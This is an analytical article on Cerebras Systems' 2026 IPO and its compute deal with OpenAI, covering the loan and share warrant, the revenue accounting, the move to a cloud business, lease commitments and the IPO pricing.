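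The two companies have also agreed to design future OpenAI models together for future Cerebras hardware. This could help with the wafer's shortage of memory, since OpenAI can choose the size of its models, which Cerebras can't do for other customers. Huxiu argues that Cerebras's whole valuation was a bet on smaller models. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. If models with 120 billion weights could soon match those with a trillion, a few wafers would be enough for most work. Otherwise, the memory shortage would keep Cerebras's machines expensive to use.

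### What Cerebras has to get right

The $20 billion depends on Cerebras delivering on time. The MRA sets the dates by which Cerebras must supply each tranche, the number of data centers it must use and their minimum capacity. If Cerebras misses the dates or its service fails too often, OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement.

Cerebras has made this promise without getting similar ones from its suppliers. It generally buys wafers and parts through individual purchase orders, has few long-term agreements that reserve manufacturing capacity, and gets some components from only one company. A supplier could therefore cause Cerebras to breach a $20 billion contract without breaking any large commitment of its own. Data centers are also a constraint. By August 2026, Cerebras had 600 megawatts of capacity under contract, less than it owes OpenAI alone.

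According to the prospectus, the MRA and some other customer agreements also stop Cerebras from working with "certain named competitors" or selling them certain products and services. Cerebras warns that this could shut it out of business with major technology companies that are leaders in AI.

The warning doesn't name the competitors, but the most obvious are other developers of leading models, such as Anthropic and Google. The restriction can't cover all sales to big technology companies, because Cerebras has since reached agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. Amazon's announced plans for the machines did not include Anthropic's models, although Amazon offers them to its cloud customers. That omission would fit a ban on serving Anthropic, but it could have other causes, such as the cost of running very large models on wafers.

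OpenAI has a clear reason to want exclusivity, because a faster coding assistant attracts customers only while competitors' assistants are slower. Cerebras could lose large sales as a result, since the developers of leading models are among the few companies that could place another order this large. The contract therefore reduces Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi but makes it harder for the company to become less reliant on OpenAI.

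### Did the deal double in value?

The companies announced the deal on January 14, 2026, without giving its terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put its value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) gave the same figure, citing the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. In April, the published value rose to more than $20 billion.

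Cerebras's first-quarter results describe "a multi-year deal with OpenAI for 750MW valued at more than $20 billion". The company's documents don't support the explanation of the difference in The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026), which described $20 billion as the value "at full expansion", meaning with the optional capacity included.

The backlog is better evidence that OpenAI's commitment did not grow. According to Claw Times, the S-1 reports a backlog of $24.6 billion on December 31, 2025, two weeks before the first reports of a $10 billion deal. Backlog excludes capacity that OpenAI only has an option to buy. It includes other customers' contracts, but Cerebras had no other known contract near this size. If the OpenAI deal were worth only a little over $10 billion, about $14 billion of the backlog would be unexplained.

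The disclosed value therefore seems to have grown without any change in the deal itself, which still covered 750 megawatts. The January sources may have left out data center costs, assumed a shorter term or been cautious in saying "more than $10 billion", which is also true of a $20 billion deal.

Cerebras will deliver the capacity over three years, but OpenAI's payments will continue for years afterwards. Claw Times wrote that OpenAI would spend the full amount, more than $20 billion, within those three years. The same site reports that Cerebras expected to earn only 15% of its backlog, or about $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027 combined, and the other $20.9 billion in 2028 or later. Investors who bought at the IPO were therefore relying mainly on what Cerebras and OpenAI would do more than 18 months later.

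### A loan that Cerebras can repay in computing time

Cerebras received the loan in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag. It was meant to speed up engineering, manufacturing and the opening of data centers. The interest rate is 6%, or about $60 million a year on the full amount. Cerebras has to repay the loan in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts, and must finish by the end of 2032.

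Cerebras can repay the loan in cash or in computing capacity, hardware or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on any part not repaid in cash. If Cerebras delivered the first 250 megawatts by the end of 2026 and then repaid the loan evenly over three years, it would owe roughly $150 million in interest if it paid in cash and none if it paid in capacity.

A loan repaid in capacity works like an advance payment, similar to the deposits Cerebras has taken from G42 and MBZUAI. The disadvantage is that Cerebras will later have to supply $1 billion of capacity without receiving new cash for it, while still paying for the electricity and staff to run the machines.

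OpenAI can demand immediate repayment of the loan, with interest, if the MRA ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI that it fails to correct. It may also be able to do so after certain other "trigger events". In these cases, OpenAI can tell the bank holding the loan money to stop following Cerebras's instructions, and can decide what happens to the money left in the account.

These terms make late delivery more dangerous for Cerebras. If OpenAI ended the contract because of delays, Cerebras could lose its largest source of future revenue and have to repay up to $1 billion at the same time. That might have been a crisis at the end of 2025, when Cerebras had about $1.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. Since the IPO, it should be able to repay the loan, and losing the revenue would do much more harm than the repayment.

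Besides 6% interest, Cerebras also gave OpenAI the right to 4,459,337 shares, which vested when the loan money arrived. Cerebras valued its shares at about $82 each when it gave G42 a warrant that December. At that value, the shares OpenAI earned by making the loan were worth about $366 million, more than a third of the amount it lent. Cerebras could hardly have accepted those terms for the loan alone. It also gave the shares to win a much larger contract, so their full value should not be counted as interest.

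### How the OpenAI warrant works

The OpenAI Warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 33,445,026 shares for $0.00001 each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in three blocks. The last column of the table uses the closing price on December 4, 2026, reported in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026).

| Shares | What OpenAI or Cerebras has to do | Value at $185 | Value at $105.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
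| 4,459,337 | OpenAI makes the loan | $825 million | $470 million |
| 5,574,171 | Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | $1,031 million | $587 million |
| 23,411,518 | Capacity reaches its agreed delivery dates, up to a total of 2 gigawatts | $4,331 million | $2,467 million |
| **33,445,026** | | **$6,187 million** | **$3,524 million** |

Cerebras had about 223 million shares after the IPO, including the extra shares that the underwriters bought and those issued to customers and suppliers earlier in 2026. If OpenAI received all 33.4 million shares under its warrant, it would own 13.0% of the enlarged total. Staff options, stock awards and Amazon's warrant could add about 56 million more shares, which would reduce OpenAI's stake to 10.7%. Huxiu gives 12%, and the percentage depends on which future shares one counts. All of OpenAI's shares would be non-voting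 Class N shares, like G42's, so OpenAI could not use them to elect directors.

OpenAI earns the whole warrant only if it buys the full 1.25 gigawatts of optional capacity on top of the 750 megawatts it has committed to buy. The prospectus doesn't give a simple rate of shares per megawatt. If the delivery block were spread evenly over the 2 gigawatts, the committed capacity would earn OpenAI about 8.8 million shares. With the other two blocks, OpenAI would have 18.8 million shares, or 7.8% of the company.

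On that assumption, the warrant works as a discount on the contract. The 18.8 million shares would be worth about $2.0 billion at $105.36, around 10% of a $20 billion contract. At the IPO price they would be worth $3.5 billion, or 17%. The warrant gives OpenAI some reason to help Cerebras succeed, because the shares would then be worth more. It also gives OpenAI a reason to use the option, because each additional stage of capacity brings more shares.

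### How much of the warrant has vested?

The 4,459,337 shares for the loan vested in January 2026. The block of 5,574,171 shares has very probably vested too. One way to earn it was for Cerebras's market value to exceed $40 billion. The test multiplies the number of shares outstanding by their average closing price over 30 days, with more weight on days of heavy trading. The price needed just after the IPO was therefore about:

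$40 billion ÷ 223.3 million shares = $179

This was slightly below the offer price. The target would have looked ambitious when the companies agreed on it in December 2025, because private investors had valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion three months before. By the time the shares went on sale, Cerebras could meet the target as long as they did not fall in early trading.

The shares closed at $311.07 on May 14 and at $224.43 on June 22. The 30-day average could have stayed below $179 only if the shares had traded far below both prices for much of the time between those dates, so OpenAI had almost certainly met the test by late June. The test applies on the first date that the average passes the threshold, so the later fall in the company's market value, to about $23.5 billion by December 4, doesn't affect the result.

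Part of the delivery block may also have vested. OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Prior, so Cerebras must have delivered some capacity. That share is about $72 million, up from $17 million in the first quarter, but it doesn't show how many of the delivery dates that count for the warrant have passed.

OpenAI must use its warrant to turn its vested rights into shares, and it seems not to have done so by June 17. At that point, Cerebras had issued Class N shares only to G42 and a Canadian data center landlord. OpenAI had little reason to hurry, since using the part that vested in January costs $45 and the warrant lasts until December 24, 2035. But the warrant expires earlier if no binding purchase commitments or payments remain between the two companies. OpenAI would then have five business days to collect its vested shares.

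### How giving away shares lowers revenue

Accountants treat shares given to a customer as a discount and subtract their value from revenue. The deduction is called contra-revenue. Suppose a café agrees to buy $1,000 of bread from a bakery over the next year, and the bakery gives the café $100 of its own shares for placing the order. The bakery receives $1,000 in cash but reports $900 in revenue. If the bread costs $600 to make, the bakery's gross profit falls from $400 to $300.

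The data center costs that Cerebras passes on reduce its gross profit as a percentage of revenue, but not in dollars. If the café also reimburses the bakery for $200 of delivery costs, the bakery's reported revenue rises to $1,100 and its costs rise to $800. Its gross profit is still $300, but that is now 27% of revenue instead of 33%.

Cerebras also publishes its own measure, "core revenue", which adds back the warrant deductions and excludes the data center costs that the company passes on. The bakery's core revenue would be $1,000. The two adjustments work in opposite directions, so core revenue can be higher or lower than reported revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras reported revenue of $193.4 million and core revenue of $191.3 million, so the costs it passed on must have been slightly larger than the warrant deductions.

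The difference was much larger in the second quarter, when Cerebras reported revenue of $180.1 million and an adjusted figure of $209.9 million, according to Associated Press' *Cerebras* (2026). Reported revenue grew 74% from a year earlier, and the adjusted figure grew 103%. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Cerebras deducted $36.4 million for customer warrants from its third-quarter revenue. Without that deduction, revenue would have been $247.2 million instead of $210.8 million. These deductions cover all customers' warrants, including G42's, so the cost of OpenAI's alone can't be determined from them.

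Core revenue is closer to what customers pay for Cerebras's own products, so it is a better guide to how fast the business is growing. But it leaves out the effect of the shares that Cerebras gave customers to win their orders. Those shares are a cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company. Reported revenue takes this cost into account, so it better shows how much Cerebras earns from a sale.

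The deductions should continue for years as Cerebras delivers the capacity. American accounting rules generally fix the value of such a warrant when the company grants it, so later changes in the share price should not affect the total much. At the $82 a share that Cerebras used for G42's December warrant, the deductions would total about $2.7 billion if OpenAI's warrant vested in full.

### Is this circular finance?

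Investors call a deal circular when companies fund each other's purchases, which can make sales look stronger than independent demand would justify. OpenAI's deal with Cerebras is circular in some respects. OpenAI lent money to Cerebras, which is using the loan to build computing capacity for OpenAI and can repay it in capacity. OpenAI also gets nearly free shares in Cerebras. Huxiu describes the companies as deeply tied because OpenAI is a customer, lender and future shareholder at once.

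The order also raised the value of the shares that OpenAI received for placing it, since it was probably the main reason Cerebras's valuation nearly tripled between its last two private funding rounds. The $40 billion condition added a direct reward for a high share price. If OpenAI later cut its purchases, the shares would probably fall, but OpenAI would keep the gain on any it had already sold.

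Cerebras discloses the warrant under related-party transactions, where American companies report dealings with directors, executives, large shareholders and their families. This gave investors some warning that the deal was not an ordinary sale between unconnected companies.

The deal differs from the most worrying kind of circular finance, in which a supplier gives a customer cash, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports it as revenue. Here the customer, OpenAI, provides the cash, both by lending to Cerebras and by buying from it. The loan is only about 5% of the contract's stated value, so it can't be paying for most of the purchases. Cerebras gives OpenAI shares, and accounting rules make Cerebras deduct their value from revenue, so the deal looks more like a large discount than like invented sales.

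The other reply is that OpenAI needs the capacity and is using it. Before the MRA, Cerebras had already helped run OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on its machines, alongside chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems To Power OpenAI With Massive 750 Megawatt Computing* (Sen, 2026). The two companies then introduced Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, The Energy Mag reports. In August 2026, Cerebras described itself as a launch partner for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

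These products are better evidence than the revenue figures that OpenAI is using the machines. Under a take-or-pay contract, OpenAI's payments show that Cerebras has delivered capacity, but OpenAI would owe the same amount if it left that capacity unused. A coding model on sale to the public shows that at least some of the machines are in use. Coding is also where speed is most likely to be worth paying for.

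But a few products don't show that OpenAI needs 750 megawatts. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* argues that demand from AI coding agents may justify the entire commitment, and presents Codex-Spark as the main reason for optimism. That is a forecast of usage several years away. OpenAI can run its models on other companies' chips, so demand for its coding tools could grow quickly without requiring more Cerebras wafers.

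The more serious danger is that OpenAI may not be able to afford everything it has ordered. On December 3, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. According to Prior, Cerebras shares fell almost 18% the next day. Oracle, which also has OpenAI as one of its largest customers, fell more than 9%, which suggests that investors were worried about OpenAI's spending in general, not only its deal with Cerebras.

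OpenAI's revenue in November was running at about $50 billion a year, about the same as in September. At full size, the Cerebras contract would take $5.0 to $6.7 billion a year, or 10 to 13% of that revenue, and OpenAI has other large suppliers to pay. The largest payments are still some years away, so one missed target doesn't show that OpenAI will be unable to make them. If OpenAI did run short of money, Cerebras might have to either sue its most important customer or accept a smaller contract.

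## Why did a chip seller start running its own cloud?

Cerebras started renting out its machines because few companies would buy them. OpenAI's order for 750 megawatts then made renting the larger part of the company's expected business. When Cerebras filed in April 2026, this shift had barely changed its revenue mix, with cloud and other services providing 29.7% of revenue in 2025, up from 27.0% in 2024. The shift had a much clearer effect on spending on property and equipment, which rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025. By June 2026, Cerebras also owed landlords more than $4 billion in future rent.

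### Selling a machine and renting it out

When Cerebras sells a machine, it usually records the revenue on delivery. The customer provides the building, pays for the electricity and bears the loss if the machine stands idle. The largest buyers paid in advance. After the sale, Cerebras earns smaller amounts from software updates and support, under contracts of one to five years.

Cerebras pays to build the machines it rents out, and it continues to own them. It also has to lease data center space, install cooling systems and backup generators, and pay for electricity and staff. The customer pays over the length of the contract, and Cerebras records the revenue over the same period.

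In an invented example, a machine costs Cerebras $600,000 to build. Cerebras can sell it for $1 million, or rent it out for four years at $400,000 a year while paying $100,000 a year for space, power and staff. If it rents the machine out, its accounts spread the building cost evenly over the four years.

| | Sale | Four-year rental |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
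| Gross profit in the first year | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Total cash gained or lost after one year | +$400,000 | −$300,000 |
| After two years | +$400,000 | $0 |
| After four years | +$400,000 | +$600,000 |

The rental earns more in the end, but Cerebras waits two years to get its money back. Fast growth makes the cash shortage worse. If the number of rented machines tripled annually, Cerebras would spend more cash than it collected each year, even though every contract was profitable.

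OpenAI's $1 billion loan helps fund Cerebras during the wait. Cerebras began repaying the loan with services in the first quarter of 2026, when it deducted $21.6 million in bills for those services from the balance. It expects to continue repaying the loan this way.

The Amazon agreement falls between the two models, because Cerebras leases out the machines but Amazon provides the data centers.

### Who pays for idle machines?

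One of the two main ways Cerebras rents out its own cloud is "Dedicated Capacity", in which a customer reserves a fixed amount of computing power for a set term. These contracts are generally take-or-pay, like OpenAI's.

Under "On-Demand", customers pay for tokens as they use them or buy bundles in advance. They can also rent machines for a set period to train a model. Many find the service through other companies' online marketplaces, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

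Cerebras bears the cost of quiet periods when it serves on-demand customers. A hypothetical data center hall might cost $35 million a year to run: $10 million in rent, $20 million for the machines, and $5 million for power and staff. A take-or-pay customer who reserves the whole hall for $50 million a year would give Cerebras a gross profit of $15 million. If Cerebras instead sold tokens at prices that would bring in $50 million from a fully busy hall, it would have to keep the machines busy 70% of the time to break even. At 50%, it would lose about $10 million a year. It could charge more per token, but then it would risk losing customers to cheaper services.

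On-demand service still helps Cerebras find larger customers. The company says many customers began this way and moved to dedicated capacity as their use grew, though it doesn't say how many.

### Reasons for the change

A company that buys a wafer-scale machine has to trust an unfamiliar chip, adapt its software and prepare a building for the machine's unusual cooling needs. Few companies bought one, and even in the first half of 2024 nearly all of Cerebras's hardware revenue came from G42. A cloud customer can try the same technology within minutes and stop using it if it disappoints.

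Demand was also moving toward inference, which suits renting. A software company's need for tokens rises and falls with the number of people using its product, and the company may not want to buy enough machines for the busiest hour. AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, increased the amount of computing each user needed. An illustrative chart in Cerebras's prospectus shows agents using 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as basic models. Cerebras also reported growing demand for its inference cloud in the second half of 2025.

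Cerebras opened its inference cloud 16 months before it signed its contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI's decision to buy capacity explains the size of the cloud business but not its start. Cerebras expected the contract to make cloud and other services a "significantly higher percentage" of revenue. The share depends partly on how much of the capacity OpenAI chooses to take as hardware.

Steadier income was another attraction. A four-year take-or-pay contract provides it, but token sales can fall as soon as customers find a better or cheaper service.

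### How far had the change gone when Cerebras filed?

"Cloud and other services" made up 29.7% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue. The inference cloud's share was smaller, because the category also includes supporting and operating machines that customers own and building custom AI models. The category brought in $17.2 million in the first quarter of 2024, before the inference cloud existed.

Cloud and other services revenue grew by $73.3 million in 2025, to $151.6 million. Cerebras attributes the growth mainly to supporting the larger number of machines it had sold to G42 and MBZUAI, which it lists first, and to rising demand for cloud inference late in the year. It doesn't say how much each contributed, but part of the growth in this category came from selling more hardware. Hardware revenue grew by $146.5 million, about twice as much.

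Investors who bought at the IPO were therefore paying for a cloud business that Cerebras had mostly yet to build. In June, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected cloud and services revenue to more than triple in 2026, which would make it over half of total revenue. Its share had reached 67% by the third quarter, based on figures from 24/7 Wall St.

### Why cloud margins fell and hardware margins rose

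Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs. For hardware, those costs are mainly wafers, other parts, assembly and warranty repairs. For cloud services, they are mainly data centers, depreciation or rental of the machines, and staff. The margins below are calculated from the prospectus's revenue and cost figures, which are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
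| Hardware revenue | 212.0 | 358.4 |
| Hardware costs | 137.3 | 204.7 |
| **Hardware gross margin** | 35% | 43% |
| Cloud and other services revenue | 78.3 | 151.6 |
| Cloud and other services costs | 30.2 | 106.2 |
| **Cloud and other services gross margin** | 61% | 30% |

Costs in cloud and other services grew by $76.0 million in 2025, slightly more than revenue did, so the business made less gross profit than in 2024 even though its sales almost doubled.

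The inference cloud probably lost money in 2025, even before the costs of research, marketing and administration. It shares a revenue category with older services such as support, which must have brought in most of the category's revenue in 2024. The category's gross profit fell from $48.1 million that year to $45.4 million in 2025, although Cerebras says support revenue grew. Unless support became much less profitable, losses on the new cloud probably caused the fall.

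Cerebras attributes the higher costs to the systems and data centers it added for inference. A company has to pay for a data center from the day it opens, even if customers take months to fill it. Cerebras's total lease costs rose from $18.9 million to $109.4 million in 2025, and $75.3 million of that was for leases shorter than a year. The total includes offices and may include research space, so not all of it counts against the cloud's margin. Still, the large share of short leases suggests that Cerebras opened much of its early cloud in space rented for less than a year.

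Cerebras doesn't explain why its hardware margin rose. It may have charged more, because in 2025 it stopped using the prices it had agreed with G42 and sold mostly to MBZUAI. It may also have spread fixed costs, such as staff, over more machines. Most of the improvement came suddenly, in the third quarter, which fits a change in prices or customers better than a gradual fall in costs.

| Gross margin | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
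|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 31% | 34% | 50% | 49% | 41% |
| Cloud and other services | 68% | 26% | 16% | 21% | 49% |

The quarterly cloud margins are more encouraging than the annual figure. In the second quarter of 2025, cloud costs jumped from $9.5 million to $24.6 million while revenue rose by only $3.2 million. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was 66% higher than in the previous quarter, but costs were only 7% higher. About half of the increase in revenue came from OpenAI's contract. The low margins of 2025 may have come largely from capacity that Cerebras opened before it had customers to fill it.

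The recovery was unlikely to last. In June, management warned that the cloud margin would fall temporarily while Cerebras rented other companies' capacity and built its own data centers, according to MarketBeat (2026). The need to rent meant that Cerebras was short of capacity, not customers. Zhitong Finance (2026) reported that second-quarter core revenue from cloud and other services was 287% higher than a year earlier.

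### Spending on machines

Spending on property and equipment, mostly machines for the cloud, rose from 8% of revenue in 2024 to 75% in 2025. Cerebras spent another $132.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third more than in the same quarter of 2025.

Cerebras could have sold some of these machines. In the first quarter of 2025, it moved $40.5 million of equipment into its own operations from inventory, which is the goods it holds for sale and the parts to make them. A year later, it moved $8.4 million of equipment from operations to inventory. Cerebras can therefore sell a machine its cloud no longer needs if it finds a buyer before the machine is out of date, but a lease is harder to get out of.

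### Leases and the credit line

At the end of 2025, Cerebras owed $318.9 million in future payments on leases that had already started, including those for its offices. It had also signed data center leases worth another $344.3 million that would start in 2026. Its largest new commitment came in March 2026, when it signed a ten-year lease on a data center in Canada with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion.

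| Lease commitments in 2026 | Minimum future payments |
|---|---|
| Leases already running on March 31, including offices | $460 million |
| Data center leases signed in the first quarter, not yet started | $2.3 billion |
| Data center leases signed in the second quarter | $1.6 billion |
| **Total** | **about $4.4 billion** |

The Canadian lease accounts for most of the second line. The total may be slightly too low because it excludes any leases from late 2025 that had not started by March 31. It is still more than eight times the company's 2025 revenue.

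Most of this does not appear on the balance sheet that Cerebras published in June. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability when the lease starts, not when the company signs it. The March 31 balance sheet therefore shows lease liabilities of $378.7 million, and the other $3.9 billion appears only in the notes.

The Canadian landlord also bought 168,509 Cerebras shares for $15.0 million. It paid $89.02 a share, the same price as investors in the last private funding round, and the IPO price two months later was twice that. Cerebras doesn't say whether the landlord made the purchase a condition of the lease, but data center space was scarce, and the chance to buy shares before an IPO may have helped Cerebras get the building.

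Landlords also wanted protection in case Cerebras stopped paying. On April 14, three days before it filed publicly, Cerebras signed a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. At first the limit was $250 million, and Cerebras could use the facility only for standby letters of credit to data center landlords and developers. In a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the landlord if the tenant doesn't. These guarantees gave Cerebras no cash to spend, and it had to set aside its own cash as security for them.

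The limit rose to $850 million on June 17, after the IPO, and Cerebras can now use the money for general purposes. The main terms are:

- Interest on loans can be 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing, and falls to 2 points above it if Cerebras meets a target for its debt relative to its earnings.
- Cerebras pays 0.375% a year on any part it doesn't use, or about $3.2 million if it borrows nothing.
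- Nearly all of the company's assets serve as security, with exceptions that include leased infrastructure.
- At the end of each quarter, Cerebras must have at least $150 million in unrestricted cash and unused credit combined.
- The facility ends on April 14, 2031.

Cerebras says the $850 million facility will help it acquire data centers faster. But that is only about a fifth of the rent it has promised, and it also has to pay for the machines. The company is relying mainly on the $6.2 billion from the IPO and on customers' payments.

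### Ten-year leases and four-year customers

The Canadian lease should run until about 2036, but OpenAI takes each block of capacity for at most five years. Even if OpenAI filled the site from the first day and fully extended its term, Cerebras would have to find another use for the building for the remaining five years.

The data center hall in the earlier example shows what this could cost. Over a four-year contract, Cerebras earns a gross profit of $15 million a year, or $60 million, and finishes paying for the machines. Then the customer leaves, and Cerebras still owes rent of $10 million a year for the six years left on the lease. If the hall stays empty, the rent uses up the entire $60 million. If a new customer arrives after two years, Cerebras still has $40 million, but it may have to buy new machines for another $80 million, because few customers will pay full price for chips that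 old.

The sums in Canada are much larger. If the payments are spread evenly, the rent is $220 million a year, and leaving the site empty for six years would cost $1.3 billion. Other tenants might take the site, but Cerebras would have to pay the landlord either way.

Cerebras could also lose money before the first customer arrives. Its lease sets when rent begins, but OpenAI pays only as Cerebras delivers capacity. If machines, power or cooling arrive late, each month of delay at the Canadian site could cost about $18 million in rent. A long enough delay could also let OpenAI end part or all of its contract, which would leave Cerebras with a building and no customer.

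Take-or-pay contracts greatly reduce the risk while they last, because OpenAI must pay for delivered capacity even if use of its products falls. OpenAI also reimburses some data center costs, so it may pay part of the rent during its contract. In August 2026, Cerebras had $25.4 billion of contracted revenue. Most of that has to pay for machines, electricity and staff as well, but the total was almost six times the company's known lease commitments.

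In the next few years, Cerebras is more likely to have too little data center space than too much. It had 600 megawatts under contract in August (The Energy Mag, *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results*, 2026), which would not cover even OpenAI's order. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, linked a 10% fall in the share price in June to the effect of the building shortage on margins.

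The risk of empty buildings therefore lies mostly in the 2030s, when the first contracts end. If data center space is still scarce then, Cerebras could fill the buildings with new customers or sublet them, perhaps at a profit. But OpenAI would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing had fallen or if other companies' chips had become much better value. Lower demand would leave other data centers empty too, so Cerebras would have to compete with them for tenants. Better chips from a rival would do less damage, because the rival's customers would still need buildings to house those chips.

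## How was the share price set, and what did buyers get?

Cerebras sold its shares at $185 each, 54% above the middle of the price range it had announced nine days earlier. The shares closed their first day at $311.07, putting investors who bought at the offer price about $4.3 billion ahead. Together, those investors owned just under 16% of the company but had about 1% of the votes.

### From $115 to $185 in nine days

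Cerebras began the roadshow on May 4 by offering 28 million shares at $115 to $125, which would have raised about $3.4 billion. That was cautious, since investors had expressed interest in more than $10 billion of shares before the formal launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras to Boost Price of IPO to as High as $160* (2026). On May 11, Cerebras raised the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems ups shares, raises range to $150 to $160* (2026). Two days later, Cerebras (2026) announced a price of $185, which was $25 above the top of the second range.

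Cerebras says that in setting the price, it and its lead banks considered factors including its prospects, recent results, and the market value of similar companies relative to their sales and earnings. The earnings comparison can't have helped much, because the business was losing money. At $185, the company's existing shares were worth 78 times its 2025 revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for expected growth.

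The banks kept $4.35 of each $185, or 2.35%. They also had an option to buy another 4.5 million shares from Cerebras within 30 days. Such an option lets banks sell investors more shares than the company has so far agreed to issue. They can then get the missing shares by using the option if the price rises, or by buying them for less on the exchange if it falls. Buying on the exchange also supports the price. Cerebras's shares rose, and the banks used the whole option. Cerebras (2026) announced on May 15 that this brought the sale to 34.5 million shares and $6.38 billion.

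### What "20 times oversubscribed" means

During a roadshow, fund managers tell the banks how many shares they want and often the most they would pay. The banks record these orders in a list called the book. The company and the banks then choose a price at which investors want more shares than are for sale, and the banks decide how many each investor gets. Until then, investors can usually change or cancel their orders.

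Investors ordered more than 20 times as many Cerebras shares as were on offer, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Taken literally, that is at least 600 million shares, nearly three times as many as the company had after the IPO. At $185 each, they would have cost at least $111 billion.

Real demand was probably much lower. A fund that wants 10,000 shares and expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for 100,000. If every fund did this, orders for 20 times the supply would mean investors wanted only twice the supply.

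The figure is also weak evidence of demand at $185. An earlier Quartz article (2026) gave the same figure on May 11, when investors had placed their orders based on a range of $115 to $125. Some may have wanted fewer shares, or none, at $185. The orders do show that $120 was too low, so Cerebras raised the price.

### The first day of trading

The shares opened at $350 on May 14 and reached $386.34, according to Converge Digest. The exchange briefly halted trading because the price was moving so fast. The closing price of $311.07 was 68% above the offer price, but anyone who bought at the opening price was down 11% by the end of the day.

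Most small investors had to buy on the exchange, but some people with connections to the company could buy at $185. Cerebras had asked the banks to reserve up to 1.5 million shares for people chosen by its management and certain long-serving employees, potentially including friends, family and business contacts. If they bought all of these shares, their combined gain at the close was $189 million. Most of these buyers could sell immediately.

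Investors who buy a newly listed company's shares on the exchange have, on average, earned less than they would have from comparable companies. The Miami Herald cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. Their shares returned an average of 3.6% a year less than those of comparable companies over the first five years. For IPOs since 2010, the gap in the first year was about 9 percentage points. Nobody can predict one company's returns from these averages, but Cerebras's price was unusually high. The newspaper put the company's closing value at about 134 times its revenue for the past four quarters.

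Feldman told Fortune (2026) that nobody knew how big the market was, then roughly calculated that the world's 47 million software engineers would spend nearly $5 trillion a year if each used $100,000 of tokens. But $100,000 is probably more than most of those engineers earn, and Cerebras would share the market with other suppliers. The calculation therefore does little to show what the shares were worth.

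### Did Cerebras miss out on $4.3 billion?

The gap between the offer price and the first day's close, multiplied by the number of shares sold, was:

($311.07 − $185) × 34.5 million = $4.3 billion

Bankers call this "money left on the table", and the amount was more than eight times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. At $311.07 a share, the company could have raised the same $6.38 billion by selling 20.5 million shares instead of 34.5 million. The earlier shareholders would then have kept about 90% of the company instead of 84%.

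The banks had some reason to prefer a low price. If Cerebras had charged $10 more per share, buyers would have paid another $345 million, of which the banks would have earned only about $8 million. The buyers were also the banks' clients, and many would buy again at the next IPO.

The $4.3 billion can also be seen as the cost of making sure the sale succeeded. Cerebras had already failed to go public once, and it needed money for machines and data centers. A price that scared off investors at the last moment could have cost it far more than a cautious one. The closing price came from trading in a small part of the company, because nearly all the earlier shareholders were still barred from selling. Investors might not have bought 34.5 million shares at $311.07 all at once.

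By November 11 the shares had fallen about 45% below $185, EconoTimes reported, so even that price was high in hindsight. But the later fall doesn't show what investors would have paid in May. At $220 a share, Cerebras would have raised another $1.2 billion, and buyers would still have gained 41% on the first day at the same closing price. The company probably missed out on some money, but much less than $4.3 billion.

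### Why the published valuations differ so much

Within about a day, press reports valued Cerebras at figures from $56 billion to $107 billion because they used different share prices and counted the shares differently.

| | 215.1 million shares outstanding | About 305 million fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $185 | $39.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| First trade, $350 | $75.3 billion | $106.75 billion |
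| First day's close, $311.07 | $66.9 billion | about $95 billion |

The smaller count covers the shares that existed right after the IPO, before the banks used their option. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) used this count to value the company at $67 billion at the close. GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* used the fully diluted count, as did the site AskFuzz, which cited Reuters for the $106.75 billion figure at the open.

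The fully diluted count adds shares that Cerebras may have to issue later. The prospectus lists 33.4 million for OpenAI, 28.4 million for staff options, 15.7 million for restricted stock units, 9.0 million for founders if the share price meets certain targets, and 2.7 million for Amazon. It also lists 3.7 million Class N shares that Cerebras had issued since the end of 2025. Adding all of these to the 215.1 million gives 308 million shares, within about 1% of the number the press used.

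Analytics Insight's *Cerebras Stock Surges 68% as 2026’s Biggest IPO Draws Strong AI Demand* (2026) gave two more figures for the company's market value at the close, nearly $70 billion and about $86 billion. The lower figure matches a share count that includes the banks' option and the new Class N shares. The higher figure implies about 276 million shares, so it probably leaves out most or all of the OpenAI Warrant.

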